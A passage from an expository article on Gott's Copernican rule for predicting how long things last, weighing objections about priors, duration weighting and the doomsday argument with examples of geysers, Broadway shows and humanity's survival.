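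Sober could answer that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers last for millions of years and many of them are about to stop. Monton and Kierland accept that this is possible, but they find it more likely that the old geyser's end would be a rare event. They base this on intuition and admit that Sober's refusal to guess is not irrational. Their reply makes a reasonable case for using age when there is no other evidence, but it gives no reason to keep using Gott's exact figures once other evidence is available.

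Gott himself cites a study that did what Sober recommends. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle analyzed 2,256 world leaders and found that, of the variables they examined, time already served was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay in power. Their finding supports considering a leader's time in office, but they learned this by collecting data on leaders.

### Other mammals and known dangers

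The closest thing to relevant data on humanity's survival is the lifetimes of other mammal species. Gott's forecast for a random mammal species assumes that these lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, as those of decaying atoms do. With an average lifetime of 2 million years, the yearly risk of extinction is then always 1 in 2 million, whatever the species' age. His age-based rule puts humanity's present risk at 1 in 200,000, ten times as high, which explains the tenfold gap between the two lower limits. The mammal figures also give humanity an even chance of lasting another 1.4 million years, compared with 200,000 under the rule.

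The upper limits nearly match because Gott's rule makes the risk of extinction fall as a species gets older, but the match depends on our present age. If *Homo sapiens* were only 20,000 years old, the rule's upper limit would be 780,000 years, while the limit from the mammal figures would stay at 7.4 million. The agreement that Gott finds sobering therefore does little to confirm his rule.

By Gott's own standards, actuarial data should take precedence over the rule. He makes an exception for humanity because, he says, the relevant data would be the lifetimes of other intelligent species, and we have none. Sober asks why it should matter so much that we know of only one human race, given how much we know about other species. Gott has a point that intelligence might make a large difference, since other mammals can't build nuclear weapons or deflect an asteroid. This is a reason to treat the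 mammal figures with caution, but it's hard to see why it would make a forecast from age alone any better.

Bostrom develops the problem further in *The Doomsday Argument*. He imagines a member of a terrorist group that will blow up Stonehenge tonight and already has the explosives in a truck. That person obviously shouldn't forecast Stonehenge's future from its age. Gott could restrict his rule to cases where we have no other relevant information, but Bostrom argues that he then couldn't apply it to humanity, because we have plenty of such information about it.

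Gott thinks this information helps little. In an interview that Glanz reported in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), he said the rule may be the best available estimate when prior information is weak, such as for the lifetime of intelligent species. He names nuclear war, drastic climate change, epidemics and asteroids as ways humanity might end, but does not adjust his range for any of them. He also makes no adjustment for the hope that genetic engineering or intelligent machines will secure a very long future. He argues that most observers would then live after the breakthrough, and asks why we are not among them.

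Even weak information can displace the rule, especially over short periods. Gott's rule gives humanity about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying out in the next century from all causes combined. If astronomers found an asteroid with a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the Earth in that time and killing everyone, nobody should go on believing the rule's figure, even though we have no actuarial data on intelligent species struck by asteroids. Good news has less effect, because if the astronomers showed that no such asteroid was coming, they would rule out only one danger, and the others might still add up to more than 1 in 2,000.

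No one can calculate the probability of extinction from nuclear war or an engineered epidemic the way astronomers calculate an orbit, and Gott is right that people's estimates differ. But the age of our species is a poor substitute for those estimates. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is some evidence about the risk from asteroids, which have been a danger throughout, but very little about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

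## Monton's later defence of Gott and the dispute over the prior

On 21 January 2005, Monton added a comment to the archive page of his and Roush's preprint. He wrote that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right", and that without other information it was reasonable to predict future duration from present age as Gott does. The page has no comment from Roush.

Monton did not say which of the four objections he had given up. In their 2006 paper, Monton and Kierland directly answer only the one about conditionalization, and their position is more cautious than the note's. They argue that in many circumstances an older thing will probably last longer than a younger one, and they accept Gott's exact figures only for someone who knows almost nothing else.

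### Indifference to time and scale

In Monton and Kierland's geyser park example, the visitor compares two geysers, one 10 minutes old and the other 10 years old. Before he reads the stopwatches, he has no reason to expect either to outlast the other, but afterwards he expects the older one to last longer. Gott's rule gives the younger geyser a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 15 seconds and 6½ hours more, and the older one the same chance of lasting between three months and 390 years more.

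These figures require the Jeffreys prior. Gott defends the prior by arguing that it agrees with the Copernican principle, but this is circular for anyone who wants independent support for his method. Monton and Kierland prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the prior from two requirements. The first is that the visitor's predictions should not depend on when he arrives, so a geyser found on a Tuesday gets the same forecast as one found on a Monday. The second is that they should not depend on the scale. If he misread the stopwatch and it actually shows 10 years instead of 10 minutes, he should keep the numbers in his forecast and change only the unit.

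Indifference to scale requires a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the duration. A duration between 1 and 2 minutes must be as probable as one between 2 and 4, because doubling the scale turns the first range into the second. The second range is twice as wide, so the probability per minute must halve whenever the duration doubles, as it does under 1/T.

Monton and Kierland call this a beautiful result that seldom applies in practice, because people are rarely so ignorant. People know, for instance, that the Sun will not last forever, which arguably limits how long anything on Earth can last. If the visitor were certain that no geyser lasts more than 10 billion years, they would give a 6-billion-year-old geyser no chance of lasting another 6 billion years, whereas Gott's rule would give it an even chance. For geysers that are minutes or years old, the limit makes almost no difference.

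Olum thinks the prior is unreasonable for any ordinary thing. Gott has suggested cutting it off at 10^5,000,000 years. Only five of those five million factors of ten lie between 1 and 100,000 years, so on the day the Berlin Wall went up, the prior would have given it a one in a million chance of lasting for a time in that range, which nobody in 1961 could have believed. Monton and Kierland address a related worry, that the prior does not add up to 1 without a cutoff. They reply that the posterior does, and that only the posterior has to represent anyone's opinion. This works for the visitor, who learns a geyser's age as soon as he meets it, but not for someone watching the first day of building in Berlin.

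### Gott-like shifts

If the Jeffreys prior is wrong for some process, one can start from a better prior and still conditionalize on the process's age. Monton and Kierland call the result a Gott-like shift if a greater age makes a longer future more probable. In their example, a couple who have been married for years will probably stay married longer from now than a couple who married weeks ago, although Gott's figures are wrong for both. In an anti-Gott-like shift, a greater age makes a shorter future more probable, as it does for people past infancy, who probably have less time left the older they are.

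*Lindy's law* is a Gott-like rule for the lifetimes of technologies and other things that do not wear out. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on the search for signs of alien technology, assumes that the average remaining life is a fixed multiple of present age. If the multiple is 1, a technology has a one in four chance of reaching twice its age, half the chance under Gott's rule. Larger multiples bring the chance closer to one half, but no finite multiple reaches it. Under Gott's rule, the average remaining life is infinite because of a few extremely long futures, even though half of all futures are shorter than the past.

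Such a shift often has an ordinary explanation. When ancient writers drew up the list of the Seven Wonders, five were standing, and only the oldest, the pyramids, survives. Gott uses this example to illustrate his rule, but Monton and Kierland suspect that people find it persuasive because a long past is a sign of sturdy construction. They stress that Gott's official argument does not depend on any explanation of this kind.

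Gott's argument depends on how the observer came to see the thing. The observer may visit at a special moment, as long as the observer has no reason to link that moment to a particular stage of the thing's life. If a tour bus takes you to watch a geyser start, you can't use its age when you leave to predict how long it will last, just as Gott's wedding guests can't predict how long the marriage will last. But if a ranger takes you to see the one moment when a geyser shoots purple liquid, you can still use the geyser's age, provided you have no idea whether that moment comes early or late in its life.

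### Longer-lived things are easier to find

Caves and Olum, following Buch, object that Gott ignores how likely an observer is to come across a thing at all. Suppose that half of all geysers last 1 hour and half last 100 hours, and you find one that has been going for 30 minutes. A short-lived geyser spends 100 times as large a share of its life near that age as a long-lived one does. Starting from even odds, you would conclude that the odds are 100 to 1 that this geyser is short-lived.

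But a long geyser is also a hundred times as likely to be shooting when you arrive. If one of each kind starts every hour, the following numbers will be in progress at a typical moment.

| | 1-hour geysers | 100-hour geysers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting each hour | 1 | 1 |
| In progress when you arrive | 1 | 100 |
| Share of these in their 31st minute | 1/60 | 1/6,000 |
| Average number in their 31st minute | 1/60 | 1/60 |

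The odds stay even. Multiplying the prior by T, to allow for the greater chance of finding long-lasting things, is called duration weighting, and it cancels the 1/T in the likelihood. If w(T) is the prior for all geysers, past, present and future, the posterior is proportional to

w(T) × T × 1/T = w(T)

for every T longer than the observed age. Age then does nothing except rule out durations that are too short.

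Caves says the extra factor of T is "not optional" for anyone who assumes random starting times. Olum tests it on radioactive nuclei, whose lifetimes physicists know. Without the factor, a nucleus that has already lasted for the average lifetime appears to have a 22 per cent chance of lasting as long again. The true figure is 37 per cent, the same as for a new nucleus.

With duration weighting, the Jeffreys prior no longer leads to Gott's rule. If w(T) is 1/T, the posterior is also proportional to 1/T, which gives no forecast. Gott's rule requires w(T) to be proportional to 1/T². Weighting by T then turns it into 1/T, and the likelihood turns it back into 1/T².

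Olum found something close to this in the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. Under the Jeffreys prior, as many shows should have closed between 100 and 200 days as between 200 and 400, but the numbers peaked at around 50 to 100 days and then fell roughly as 1/T^1.7. That is close enough to 1/T² to explain much of Gott's success with established shows, though it gives them about a 62 per cent chance of doubling their age, rather than 50. Gott's rule does worse for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's records the chance was 78 per cent.

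Monton and Kierland read Caves and Olum as denying that age can help with prediction. But age can be very informative when it rules out short durations. In the example above, a 30-minute-old geyser has an even chance of lasting another hour, while a 2-hour-old one is certain to, because it can only be a 100-hour geyser. So even with duration weighting, the older geyser is expected to last longer, as in Gott's argument. The objection is therefore a much bigger problem for Gott's figures than for the central claim of the 2006 paper.

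### What the prior describes

Monton and Kierland mainly reply that Gott never said his prior was for all the processes that will ever exist. The prior can describe only the processes in progress now. It would then already include the weighting by duration, and adding another factor of T would count that weighting twice. They find this reading reasonable because both geysers are in progress when the visitor applies Jaynes's test of scale.

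Caves agrees with the mathematics. He notes that Gott's rule follows if the Jeffreys prior holds for phenomena in progress, which is equivalent to a prior of 1/T² for all phenomena. He adds that 1/T² is the only prior that favours no scale when one rescales a phenomenon's past and future together. So both sides arrive at Gott's rule for someone who can identify no time scale. They disagree in substance only when there is information about the whole class, such as theatre records or decay rates, and then Caves and Olum are right that that information needs weighting.

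The other two replies use empirical information to prevent the cancellation. Duration weighting assumes that starting times are spread evenly, but you might know that every geyser in the park is erupting now, in which case long ones would be no more likely to be found than short ones. Or you might know that visitors usually come across geysers at a particular stage, so that the likelihood is not 1/T. Monton and Kierland point out the irony that Gott's critics, who accuse him of reasoning without evidence, rely on an assumption that evidence could overturn. Both replies are correct, but they show only that age can be informative, not that Gott's exact figures are right.

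### An unknown decay rate

Gott accepts duration weighting when you have data on how long such things last, but says the result is different when you don't. He makes this argument about the sizes of towns, but the mathematics is the same for durations. Suppose each thing of some kind has a constant chance λ of ending per unit of time, so that their durations follow the distribution λe^(−λT). If you know λ, weighting by T cancels the likelihood, as Caves and Olum say. If you don't, Gott gives λ its own Jeffreys prior, 1/λ, and averages over its possible values.

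For each λ, the weighted distribution is proportional to Te^(−λT), and it has to be multiplied by λ² to add up to 1. Averaging over λ then gives

∫ λ² T e^(−λT) × (1/λ) dλ = T × 1/T² = 1/T

This is the Jeffreys prior again, now for things in progress, and Gott's rule follows.

The result depends on making the weighted distribution add up to 1 separately for each λ. Suppose you weight by T without doing this, and keep the single factor of λ from the original distribution:

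∫ λ T e^(−λT) × (1/λ) dλ = T × 1/T = 1

The prior is now flat, so there is no forecast.

The choice between these calculations depends on whether finding something in progress is evidence that such things last a long time. Normalizing separately for each λ treats it as no evidence. Suppose all geysers last equally long, either 1 hour or 100 hours, and you don't know which. If you walk up to a random spot where one starts every few weeks, you are a hundred times as likely to find it shooting if geysers last 100 hours. Learning that it started 30 minutes ago favours short geysers by the same factor, so the odds stay even. If you instead search until you find a shooting geyser, you will succeed in either case, so odds of 100 to 1 in favour of short geysers are correct. Gott's reply therefore works only for an observer who was bound to find something.

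Gott's rule can also be derived from an unknown rate through Laplace's rule of succession. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) argues that Gott's derivations are flawed but that his formula is plausible and equivalent to Laplace's rule, which treats every possible chance of surviving a year as equally likely beforehand. Under Laplace's rule, a thing that has survived n years has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of surviving m more, which for large n is close to Gott's n/(n + m). This derivation doesn't require a random visit, because survival is evidence that the yearly risk is low, much as it is for the pyramids. But it assumes that the risk is the same every year and that everything, from a soap bubble to a mountain range, has an even chance of surviving its first year.

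### Two plays at once

In his Crooked Timber post against the rule, the philosopher Brian Weatherson questions whether it is consistent. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. Gott's rule gives B an even chance of still running in 10 weeks. The two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives an even chance that both will still be running then. If these probabilities are equal, A is certain to be running if B is. Nothing about the plays could justify that certainty, and the rule itself gives A only a 10 in 11 chance.

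Commenters on the post replied that the joint run is not a separate process, and that the rule applies to each play but not to the combination. Weatherson answered that any event can be part of a combination. He argued that if knowing this is enough to disqualify the rule, the rule never applies, and that otherwise it leads to absurdity.

His argument defeats the rule as a universal formula. The Bayesian version avoids the problem, because a person can give Jeffreys priors to A and B and calculate the joint run from them. If the plays are independent, the chance that both last 10 more weeks is 1/2 × 10/11, or about 45 per cent. But the rule does not specify which durations should get the Jeffreys prior and which should be calculated. That choice is easy for two plays but not for humanity, where one can count years, births or the lifetime of a civilisation.

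### Observing our own species

A visitor can find a geyser before it starts or after it stops, but humans can observe the human race only while it exists. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) applies his argument to our species by assuming that you are "a random intelligent observer". Monton and Kierland leave open whether this changes the forecast. They mention the self-indication assumption, roughly the idea that your existence is a reason to think there are more observers, but say that its effect on Gott's argument is beyond the scope of their paper.

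Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, shows that what an observer can infer from humanity's age depends heavily on how the observer arrives. He imagines an alien who learns that age. If the alien might have come before or after our time, the age gives no reason to expect a short future, because the alien was more likely to arrive during a long history than a short one. If the alien was going to search until it found a civilisation, and all civilisations last equally long, the age does favour a short future. This is the same distinction as in the geyser case, and it is difficult to decide which alien we resemble.

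Olum thinks we should reason as people who might not have existed. In a thought experiment he takes from Leslie, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If you were bound to exist, you should be about 99 per cent confident of heads. If you might not have existed, tails gave you a hundred times as many chances to exist, which offsets the evidence from your room number and makes the odds even. Olum argues that not everyone can reason as though they were bound to exist, since at most ten people could have been guaranteed a room whichever way the coin fell. Applied to humanity, his view cancels the doomsday argument's shift towards early extinction.

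The drawback of the self-indication assumption is that it favours large populations in every context. Bostrom gives the example of a philosopher who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe, because one predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other and is therefore a trillion times as likely. Olum mostly accepts this consequence, but suggests that theories describing larger universes might deserve less initial credence.

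Lacki rejects the doomsday argument in a way that avoids this drawback. He begins with a parable in which a teacher reasons that we are unlikely to live at the exact centre of history. Since about 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number still to come is not between about 100 and 120 billion, though it could be zero or many trillions. If our position is random, this inference is as valid as Gott's, which excludes the two ends of history instead of the middle. Lacki cites Monton and Roush on this point, so it may be part of what they meant when they said that Gott's predictions are weaker than they look.

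The Bayesian version favours a short future because it uses a likelihood of 1/N, where N is the total number of observers. Lacki objects that the same likelihood supports solipsism. If you start with a one in a billion chance that you are the only conscious person, and the alternative is a world of 100 billion people, the odds become 100 to 1 that you are alone. He argues that someone with your memories and knowledge of history could only have been born around now. A short human history and a long one both contain that person, so your birth rank favours neither.

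Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend the 1/N factor. They too define a person, Alice, by everything about her, including her birth rank k. She can exist only if N is at least k, and increasing N beyond k does not make her existence more likely. But they also include the probability that the reasoner is Alice and not one of the other N − 1 people. They compare this to writing a program that will analyse its user's memories, when the programmer cannot predict which of N people will use it.

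The statistician Radford Neal rejects this step, partly because the last survivor of a catastrophe would have to conclude that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but say it would hardly affect her, since she would know so much about the past. They add that any sound statistical method misleads people who get unusual data. This is a good defence of the method's consistency, but the analogy with the computer program assumes that its N users already exist, whereas the argument is meant to establish whether our future contains those people. The effect can also be stronger than Brewer and colleagues suggest. The inference lowers the odds of a total of 10²⁰ people, which a galaxy-wide civilisation could reach, relative to a total of 200 billion by a factor of 500 million.

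Even if the 1/N likelihood is right, Gott's range follows only if we use the Jeffreys prior, and Olum doubts that this prior suits humanity. He thinks a sensible prior has two peaks, one for a disaster fairly soon and one for a very long future after we colonise the galaxy. If he is also right about duration weighting, our age rules out only total durations of less than 200,000 years and doesn't change the relative size of the two peaks.
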